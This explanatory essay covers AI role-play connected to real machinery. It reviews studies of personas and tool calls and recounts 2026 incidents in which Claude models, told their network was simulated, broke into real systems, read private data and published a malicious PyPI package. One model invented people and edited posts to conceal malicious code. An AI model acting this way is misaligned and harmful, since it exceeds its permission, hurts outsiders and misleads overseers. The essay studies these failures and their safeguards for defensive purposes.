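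Simplicia and Doomimir don't settle this question, partly because they are talking about different systems. Simplicia is talking about the models of her day. She says a language model isn't an agent that has a model, because "the model is the model". Doomimir answers, "For now." He expects more powerful systems to search for ways to reach goals, whatever today's models do.

The director's input is identical in all four versions of the ship, so an actress waiting for a real engine couldn't tell when she had one. She might gamble, but she couldn't save her bad behaviour for the real engine. If the owner adds a description of the real engine to the prompt, she can wait for that description before misbehaving, and good behaviour with the simulator becomes weaker evidence of how she would behave on the ship.

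### What a role changes

Much of the disagreement about "only playing a role" goes away if we separate two probabilities. Suppose that only the director's order can bring the engine to full power. Then

P(full power | role) = P(order | role) × P(full power | order)

The role appears in the first factor on the right but not in the second, because the dispatcher never receives it. Suppose a director playing a reckless commander orders full ahead in 18 of 100 runs, one playing a cautious harbour pilot does so in 2, and the wiring works 95% of the time. The engine then reaches full power in 17.1% of the commander's runs and 1.9% of the pilot's. That is nine times as often for the commander, but the shaft turns at the same speed whichever character gave the order.

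The best evidence that a story changes a model's choice of actions comes from Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*. They built three text games with the same structure and menu of actions: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. The player investigated a disease on an island in one game, a computer fault at a company in another, and a diamond theft in a mansion in the third. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions, using ten personality descriptions.

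The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. The models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. These habits often didn't help. In the medical game, more talking went with less success for two of the three models, and so did more testing in the mansion. Similarly, the ship's director might give more throttle orders during a chase than during a harbour inspection, even if both stories offered the same list of orders.

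Personality still mattered within a single story. In the medical game, one model's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on its personality description. But few descriptions had the same effect in all three stories, and those that did tended to name an action on the menu, such as "prefers learning through conversation". When Wang and colleagues replaced the action words in one such description with more abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. So a character sheet that says the character loves full throttle may affect the engine more reliably than one that says "bold".

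### Playing villains

A villain might seem the most dangerous role to connect to an engine. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models play villains. The study used 800 characters from 325 scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, was at the top level, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, was at the bottom. The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue the scene.

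Other language models then marked the inconsistencies between the performance and the character, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total of the deductions, Dₘ is the largest single one and T is the number of turns the character spoke. A performance of four turns with two faults, of severity 2 and 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

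The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, and the drop from egoists to villains was small. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with plain aggression. Whether the instructions were in the first or third person made little difference.

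Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayal of villains to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. That is plausible, but villains may also be harder to write, and they made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection used to build the test. The judges were also language models and could share the weaknesses they were marking.

These scores measure how convincing a villain is, not how much harm he orders, so they are no reason for comfort. On the ship, a crude villain who shouts for full power would do more harm than a subtle one who spends the evening forging the smuggler's papers, because the engine is real.

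### Other parts, other effects

The cadet's role may matter as well as the director's. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had models play pairs of unequal rank, such as a head chef and a sous chef, in which one character asked the other for something unsafe. In all six models, the character being asked complied more often when the one asking had the higher rank, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. The effect is small, but it could apply here because the cadet plays a captain, who outranks everyone else on board.

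A role can also affect what the model does afterward. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a model's internal activity to measure how far a role had moved it from its usual assistant character. The researchers gave the model a role and an unrelated question, followed by a harmful request. Playing an angel or a demon moved the model about equally far from the assistant character, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon. It very rarely gave harmful answers when it stayed close to the assistant character.

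Unlike these studies of rank and demons, which measured the models' words, *The Shadow Self* (2026) judged agents' actions. It found a similar pattern with personas that expressed no harmful intent. On one of its measures of misaligned behaviour, agents with careful or public-spirited personas scored 17.62%, compared with 21.75% for those with selfish or risk-tolerant ones.

How much a role matters also depends on the model. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona stopped Anthropic's Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An owner who tested the ship's story with one model would have learned little about how another would behave.

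Playing a role may also make a model follow its owner's rules less reliably. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the same tasks with and without a persona. Answers with the persona had more expert detail, but strict instruction-following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. If the ship's only protection were a sentence in the prompt forbidding engine orders in harbour, giving the director a character could make that sentence less reliable.

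### Do words predict tool calls?

A 2024 robotics study found that fictional framing could lead robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful actions. More recent work on software agents suggests that a model's text is a poor guide to which tools it will call.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools from fields such as medicine and finance, and analysed 17,420 runs. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in its final answer after it had already made the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs even when the instructions stressed safety. Changing the wording of the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected.

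Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs of matched requests, some in plain chat and some with tools available. Across the five models tested, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The prompts weren't identical, however, because the versions with tools named the tools, which may itself have encouraged the models to use them.

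They also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its level in ordinary chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. So a model's tendency to refuse to say something seems to overlap only partly with its tendency to refuse to do it.

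Training on words can sometimes improve both what a model says and what it does. In a small trial, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals, along with 80 harmless exchanges. Some of the models then made fewer harmful tool calls, though they had only practised refusing in words. Another also made fewer harmful calls, but it stopped making some harmless ones too.

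None of these results isolates the effect of fiction. Gupta and colleagues included role-play as one way of phrasing a request, but their main figures combine it with the other phrasings.

### Testing a tool call inside a story

To test whether a model treats a tool call in a story differently from a line of dialogue, one would have to vary the story and the tool separately. Suppose the ship is moored, and the prompt says so and describes the director's tool as controlling the real engine. In half the runs the story is a chase, and in the other half the model is helping with an ordinary watch. Within each half, the model has the tool in some runs and in the others can only write what a person on the bridge would say. The table gives invented figures for how often it might order full ahead.

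| | Spoken line only | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| During a chase story | 70% | 10% |
| During an ordinary watch | 5% | 4% |

Here the story raises spoken orders by 65 percentage points but calls by only 6. That would be good evidence that the model lets its characters give orders that it won't carry out. If the story had raised calls to 68%, the model would be treating them as more dialogue.

The model might make few calls for another reason, such as being bad at the format. So the experiment should include a second tool with the same name and format, which the prompt describes as moving a virtual engine. If the model calls that tool freely during the chase but still avoids the real one, the difference must come from the tools' described effects. The experimenters would need many runs because each line is a random draw. They would also have to count calls in the dispatcher's log, because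 the model can write a refusal and still make the call.

The transcripts could add to the evidence. A director might narrate the captain roaring "Full ahead" without attaching a request, or it might interrupt the story to ask whether the ropes are off. Either would be stronger evidence than the model's statement that it took the scene for a simulation, which some models made in the incidents of 2026.

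This experiment couldn't work on the ship as first described, because the director's prompt doesn't mention a real engine. If the director kept "Full ahead" in the middle of a sentence, where the parser ignores it, that might just be the usual way to punctuate dialogue.

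## What happened when models were told that a real network was a simulation?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its Claude models had attacked real computer systems during exercises it had told them were simulations. These incidents are the nearest real counterpart to the wired ship, because each model had a fictional task and a false description of its surroundings, while software carried out its tool calls on real machines.

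Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes the fourth and partly withdraws the first explanation.

### A sealed exercise with a way out

Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard test of hacking skill. The model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information called the flag. The company Irregular built the exercises for Anthropic.

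The prompts said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on, and neither company had noticed. The prompts also didn't say which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure what they could do.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident, then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. There were seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

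### What the models concluded

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made its task impossible. It tried to end the exercise with the command meant for that, but a second configuration error had disabled the command, and seven more attempts during the run also failed. Between attempts, it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, took control of it, changed its settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's private information. It never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed the machine was part of the exercise, and only 1% of the reasoning it wrote between actions raised the possibility that the owner was unconnected to the exercise.

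Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the correct target without finding the flag, then came across the real company's website. It noted that the site was real and had 433 real users, but reasoned that the site must still be part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read private chats and deleted an account, and gave up only when the site stopped responding.

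The third model was an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. About 200 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

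Mythos 5 went furthest. It decided to publish a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for the fictional company's staff to install it. When it tried to register, it wrote that the site's defences seemed "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. Its reasons included that it didn't recognise the genuine authorities vouching for its connections and that the systems gave the year as 2026.

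Mythos 5 then took more than a thousand actions to get the package online, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package within an hour, before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new software for malware. One of them leaked its login details, and Mythos 5, which had described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise, used these to enter the firm's live database.

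There is some outside confirmation that the package was real. The journalist Hakan (2026) reported in *Edition 14* of a newsletter on online research that a member of a group tracing AI agents' activity on the web had identified the package on PyPI.

### An operational failure?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that most of the fault lay with the people and software around the models. This view is reasonable, because the prompts had misled the models about the internet and their task was to attack other systems. Hacking exercises also often contain realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. The newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real company, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models would behave better. Anthropic still thought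 that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves to the company's explanation, motivated reasoning and recklessness, while still holding that the set-up had contributed. It also concluded that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model can obey the first sentence even if the internet turns out to be available. The second only describes the model's situation, so if it is false, the model has no instruction against using the internet.

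In its September assessment, Anthropic still identified the same two faults but called the first one biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. The second, recklessness, meant that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

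Part of the evidence for bias comes from a comparison. Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. For the research model, the figures were 66% for fresh copies and 31% for the original while it was weighing the evidence.

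This comparison counts less against Mythos 5 than it seems to, because the fresh copies saw each result without the earlier context. Someone who has been told that everything is a simulation has a reason to read an ambiguous sign differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, each one divides the odds in favour of a simulation by three. Mythos 5 saw far more than five such signs, but after only five the odds would have fallen from 99 to 1 to 99 to 243, making the real internet about 71% likely.

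The signs that a network is real may not be independent, because a very good replica would produce all of them together. Someone who already believes they are in such a replica can therefore explain away any number of genuine certificates and working websites. Mythos 5 did roughly this when it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A better test is to look for something that even a good replica would probably get wrong. The research model tried this but misread the results. Mythos 5 never tested the question systematically, although it had well over a thousand actions in which to do so.

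### Rerunning the transcripts

Anthropic used a method called resampling to find out what had influenced the models' choices. Researchers cut a transcript, change a detail, run the model many times from there and count how often it does the same thing. For longer reruns, another model simulates the network's replies. A single transcript contains only one of the many continuations the model might have written, and resampling estimates how common that continuation was.

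The researchers change what the model reads to see whether it still issues the command. This is the same kind of intervention as swapping the director's line before it reaches the parser to see whether the engine responds, but it happens one step earlier.

| Model and moment | What the researchers changed | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Nothing | It went ahead in about 45% |
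| | Added signs of a real system | Still about 45% |
| | Added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model, at the point where it had stopped | Nothing | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It never stopped |
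| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | Nothing | It acted against the site in about 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It never acted against the site |

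Mythos 5 noticed the added signs of reality. With them, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. In one, it wrote that the site looked real or was "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless". It treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue, and only a flat statement that the target was real removed enough doubt to change what it did.

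Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, so more proof of that made almost no difference. Its mistake was about whether it had permission. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, and whether that covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that nobody had. In one exchange it first gave a 95% chance that it was authorised, then ended by saying it should have stopped as soon as it reached the real site. During the attack, it almost never questioned whether it was authorised.

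The research model's result undermines the most encouraging part of the July account. The model that stopped "on its own" carried on in more than nine out of ten reruns. It might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 200 actions would be 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. But if it carried on because it had settled on an explanation, later actions wouldn't bring new chances to stop, and it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

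In another test, researchers changed the instructions so that the same model could end a broken task without penalty by giving a valid reason. It then abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had sought the same way out in January but hadn't been able to use it.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule at the start of a prompt may therefore have less effect as the model adds thousands of lines of its own work.

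The edited transcripts used for resampling still contain everything the model did before the cut, so some of the bad behaviour in the reruns may continue what was already there. Other language models did most of the grading, and people couldn't check all of it. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Did Mythos 5 know?

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package, though nothing it had learned in the meantime justified the change.

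The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked the ordinary question and 27% of the time when the researchers described its reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Overall, when the researchers challenged it after it had admitted some risk, it went back to insisting that it was in a simulation 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

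Researchers also examined the model's internal activity, including with a tool that describes it in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real, though the model had written nothing of the kind. This could mean the model had doubts it didn't express, but the tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

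This doesn't show that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being misleading, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The shifting answers would also fit the role-play account, which holds that a model produces whatever suits the conversation so far. Whether a model is lying or role-playing, its statement that it thought it was in a simulation is poor evidence of why it acted.

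### Training in simulated worlds

The assumption that nothing is real may come partly from training. Many of the environments in which models practise using tools are simulations, so the assumption is usually correct there. Anthropic suspects that this may lead its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were fake. In one, it needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without permission could be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox "anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but a model that habitually drops ordinary caution in simulations could do real harm if it mistakes a real system for one.

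This behaviour became rarer during training, so the training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic found no single cause, but it did find that exercises rewarding a model for accepting that a task is impossible would probably have helped. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one, which it now calls a mistake. In a later comparison, graders scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

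### Newer models in a copy of the exercise

To see how other models would behave, Anthropic built a copy of the situation, in which a model has to capture a flag but can do so only by going beyond the task's stated limits. An automated tester simulated the surrounding internet. The researchers counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

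Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The figure for the older Opus 4.7, which had attacked the real company, was 22%, so the rate doesn't fall steadily from one generation to the next.

The copy was itself a simulation, which makes these rates hard to interpret. In every run where a model did serious harm, it had said it believed the situation was fake in some way, and it was right. In about a quarter of these runs with Mythos 5, the model accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

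A model harms nobody if it damages only systems it correctly believes are fake, but the rates matter for the real world if it also mistakes real systems for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary exercise.

Replaying the real transcripts also gave mixed results. Opus 5 always declined to take the next step from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its package, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23% of reruns. But Opus 5 almost never declined from the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

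The problem also appears outside hacking exercises. In a set of simulated programming jobs that a model could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in), Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that wasn't involved in the incidents, had the highest rate at 70%.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, improved further. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent Claude models, apart from its sister version, that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic accepts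 that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The 3.1% figure may be too low for real work if suspecting a test makes the model more careful, or too high if suspicion makes it less careful, as happened with Mythos 5.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident without the false statement about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The models' task was to attack a simulated network, and AISI ran it 122 times across seven models.

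In ten of those runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Also in AISI's tests, one run left public messages and working accounts that later runs found and used. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no cooperation between models in the incidents it had studied.

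These tests cast doubt on the July explanation. If a false claim about the internet had been the main problem, Mythos 5 should have behaved much better without it. But AISI also made mistakes that make the comparison harder to interpret. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary before. Still, some of the runs with bad behavior had correct instructions and a way to reach the solution, so the faulty prompt can't explain all of it.

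AISI was unsure how far the models understood that they were dealing with real people, and described the evidence as mixed. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own later assessment of the case found serious overreach and dishonesty.

AISI then published further findings. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded during its attacks that the targets were simulated, and sometimes carried out an action after acknowledging that it would do harm. It also reports that stating explicitly that there was a real person at the other end didn't reduce the rate of attacks. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's reruns, in which one plain statement stopped the upload, but Anthropic's statement described a computer and AISI's described a person. A model that can accept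 that computers are real while treating the people as actors may find a claim about a person easier to dismiss.

Most of the detailed evidence about the four Claude incidents still comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that are easy to mistake for this investigation. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's own August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. The second, from November, is about how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic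 using AI to speed up its own development?* that this work is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

### How close is this to the ship?

In these hacking exercises, Anthropic and AISI had told the models to break into something, so breaking into the wrong thing was an extension of the task, whereas the cadet asks only for an exciting chase. Some of the models did have a part to play, such as an employee of a made-up company, but they were solving a problem rather than writing dialogue. The incidents are therefore better evidence about acting on a false picture of one's surroundings than about playing a character.

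The Claude models also had much more general tools than the ship's director, which can send only one kind of order to one engine that somebody has to connect first. The models could run programs and contact any reachable address, so they found real targets that nobody had meant to connect. Properly isolating the test environment would have prevented the harm, as Anthropic says, but the ship's engine is connected on purpose.

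General tools also let the models check whether the network was real. They could inspect certificates, look up companies and compare dates, so it makes sense to criticize their reasoning as biased. That criticism doesn't apply to the director in the original example, because its input contains no evidence about the engine to misread. If it orders full ahead, it hasn't made a reasoning mistake that a better model would have avoided.

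That would change if the owner started sending it readings. If the readings showed full power but no speed, a director inclined to assume it was in a simulation could blame a badly programmed game and ask for full power again.

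## How can a storytelling system be kept from moving a real machine?

The ship's owner can prevent the accident without changing the story, because four of the five conditions for acting are outside the text.

Engineers usually try to remove a danger before they try to guard against it. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, takes this approach to ships that partly run themselves. Under its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), hazards should be "eliminated wherever possible", and designers should reduce the risk from any that remain. For the role-play, that means leaving the real engine disconnected from the story, if the owner is willing.

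### Keeping the engine out

The safest choice is to give the director no path to the engine. Its text then affects only what appears on the screen, as in an ordinary role-play. The drawback is that the deck won't shudder when the captain calls for speed.

The owner can recover some of that realism by letting information flow only from the engine to the director. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from six other countries, covers AI connected to the systems that run physical equipment, such as dams and water treatment works. It recommends sending data out of the equipment's network without giving the AI "persistent inbound access". While an engineer tests the ship's engine, the director could receive the real shaft speed and work it into the chase, but nothing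 it wrote could reach the engine.

This arrangement fails if somebody adds a wire later, for example a technician who joins two networks to avoid running another cable. It also fails if "no wire" only means that the director has no engine tool. A model that can run programs may find a route nobody intended, as some did in the misconfigured hacking exercises. IMO recommends that owners review the document describing a ship's operation whenever the ship's hardware, software or management changes, which might catch a connection like the technician's.

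The next safest choice is a simulated engine with its own password and network. In the earlier setup, a technician could switch from the simulator to the ship's engine by editing one address. With separate networks, an order sent to the engine's address can't reach it. If somebody also connects the networks, the engine controller still rejects the simulator's password.

A good simulator costs money, and its virtual ropes are only as realistic as the programmer made them. The separation between the simulator and the real machine can also weaken over time, because people reuse passwords and tend to add real parts to simulators. CISA advises operators to start on equipment built for testing and move to more realistic systems as the AI matures, including "hardware in the loop", which usually means connecting a real controller to a simulated machine. This is sensible, but if the owner borrows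 the ship's spare engine controller, it may still have the real password stored.

### Limiting what can reach the engine

If the owner wants the real propeller to turn, the parser should at least accept only structured commands. Prose alone would then no longer move anything, and this restriction is easy to implement with current models.

The format can also exclude the most dangerous orders. If the power field accepts only values from 0 to 20%, the director can't request full power, even if full power would suit the plot. But the director can still attach a valid request because a fictional captain is in a hurry. Even 20% is too much if a diver is inspecting the propeller, and the format can't check for that.

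A physical switch gives stronger protection. Suppose turning off a key beside the throttle breaks the circuit that carries the director's orders. The director then has no connection to the engine, and nothing it writes can turn the key back on. The drawback is that somebody has to be on board to turn it. That person can also take the key away while working on the propeller shaft. The IMO similarly recommends measures to stop machinery "being autonomously or remotely-activated" while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it.

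This switch is easy to build badly. If the key only sends its position to the harness, which stores it as "live" or "simulation", any program that can change the stored word can override the key. Somebody may also turn the key for a demonstration and forget to turn it back, so the bridge needs a lamp that shows when the director has control.

The crew also need a way to take back control. For systems that navigate a ship, IMO says the override should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control" and should work immediately. A stop button that sends a message to the harness would not be enough, because the harness may be what has failed.

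### Interlocks and trips

Protection in or beside the engine controller can still stop orders that get this far. This addresses the last of the five conditions, that nothing between the text and the engine reliably stops the order.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes interlocks, which block a dangerous action before it happens, from trips, which detect that equipment has left its safe limits and return it to a safe state. If the ship's interlock failed to block a dangerous order, a trip could still close the throttle once the strain on any rope passed a set limit.

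Interlocks reset themselves, so once the ropes are off, the next order goes through. But HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good reason. On the ship, if the interlock failed, a self-resetting trip would drop the engine to idle, the rope would go slack and the strain would return to normal. The trip would then reset, and the director's next "Full ahead" would jerk the rope tight again. This could repeat until the rope broke.

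Speed limits also help, but a maximum shaft speed of the kind a Model Hardware Standard driver might list protects the engine, so the owner would need a lower limit for use in harbour. The controller could also let each order expire after ten seconds unless a new one arrives, so that the engine wouldn't keep running after the cadet had closed the chat.

These devices can get in the way of ordinary work. Crews sometimes run an engine gently against a rope to swing the ship away from the quay. If an interlock forbids this, they will ask for a bypass, and somebody may leave the bypass on. Sensors also break, and an interlock for ropes doesn't protect the diver.

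Stopping isn't always safe. An idling engine is harmless at the quay, but in a busy channel it could leave the ship drifting towards the rocks. IMO therefore wants ships to have at least one predefined "fallback state" to enter when they can no longer operate within their limits. CISA similarly recommends a way to return to manual control or to automation without AI.

### Asking a person

The owner can also have a person approve each order before it reaches the engine. This restores some of the judgement the engineer provided before the ship had direct control. CISA tells operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". OT is operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.

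People are not very reliable safeguards. HSE says designers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred. These figures are only a rough guide to the ship, because they describe people who must act to prevent an accident, whereas the ship's engine stays still unless an approver acts.

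The greater risk is that the person approving requests gets used to saying yes. If 99 of every 100 are harmless, he will probably stop reading them closely. A screen that shows only "ahead, 100%" also gives him no more information than the dispatcher has. The IMO says people taking control of an autonomous ship should have "ample time and sufficient information", so the screen should show the state of the ropes and the last few lines of the story. Better still, he could stand where he can see the quay.

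All this can take half a minute, which is a long wait in a chase. One compromise is to approve a plan in advance. IMO does this for routes, saying that a navigation system's use of a voyage plan "should not be possible without an approval" by the master. The master could similarly allow any order up to 20% for the next ten minutes, provided the ropes are off. That would save time, but he would be approving orders before they were written.

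CISA's guidance weighs against giving the job to a second language model. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can be unreliable and invent false information. On the ship, a second model would remove the risk of boredom, but if it read the same story, it could also make the same mistake as the first.

### Ten movements or a thousand

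Two mediocre safeguards can work well together. Suppose the ship uses the phrase-search parser and the director writes a million lines. Using invented figures, say the parser misreads 1 line in 1,000 as a command, the approver wrongly passes 20% of these, and the interlock misses 5% of those the approver passes. Of the 1,000 misread lines, 10 would get past both safeguards.

Suppose the harness also stores a setting that marks the session as a simulation. When the setting is on, the harness skips the approver and the interlock lets everything through. Somebody then connects the real engine and forgets to turn the setting off. The table shows what would happen if the setting stayed on for all million lines.

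| | Both safeguards working | False "simulation" setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misread as commands | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the approver | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left after the interlock | 10 | 1,000 |

The setting makes unwanted movements a hundred times as common, even though the approver is just as careful and the interlock isn't broken. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards meant to back each other up.

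The mistake is in the multiplication. The chance that both safeguards let an order through is

P(both fail) = P(approver passes) × P(interlock misses | approver passes)

The last term is the chance that the interlock misses an order that the approver has passed. If the approver and the interlock fail independently, that chance is 5%, and the product is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. With the false setting, both terms are 100%.

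A competent programmer might build such a setting because one line of code that switches off both safeguards in simulations solves two real problems. In a genuine simulation, asking a person to approve every virtual order is a nuisance, and an interlock that responds to the ship's actual ropes would stop the virtual ship from ever leaving the quay.

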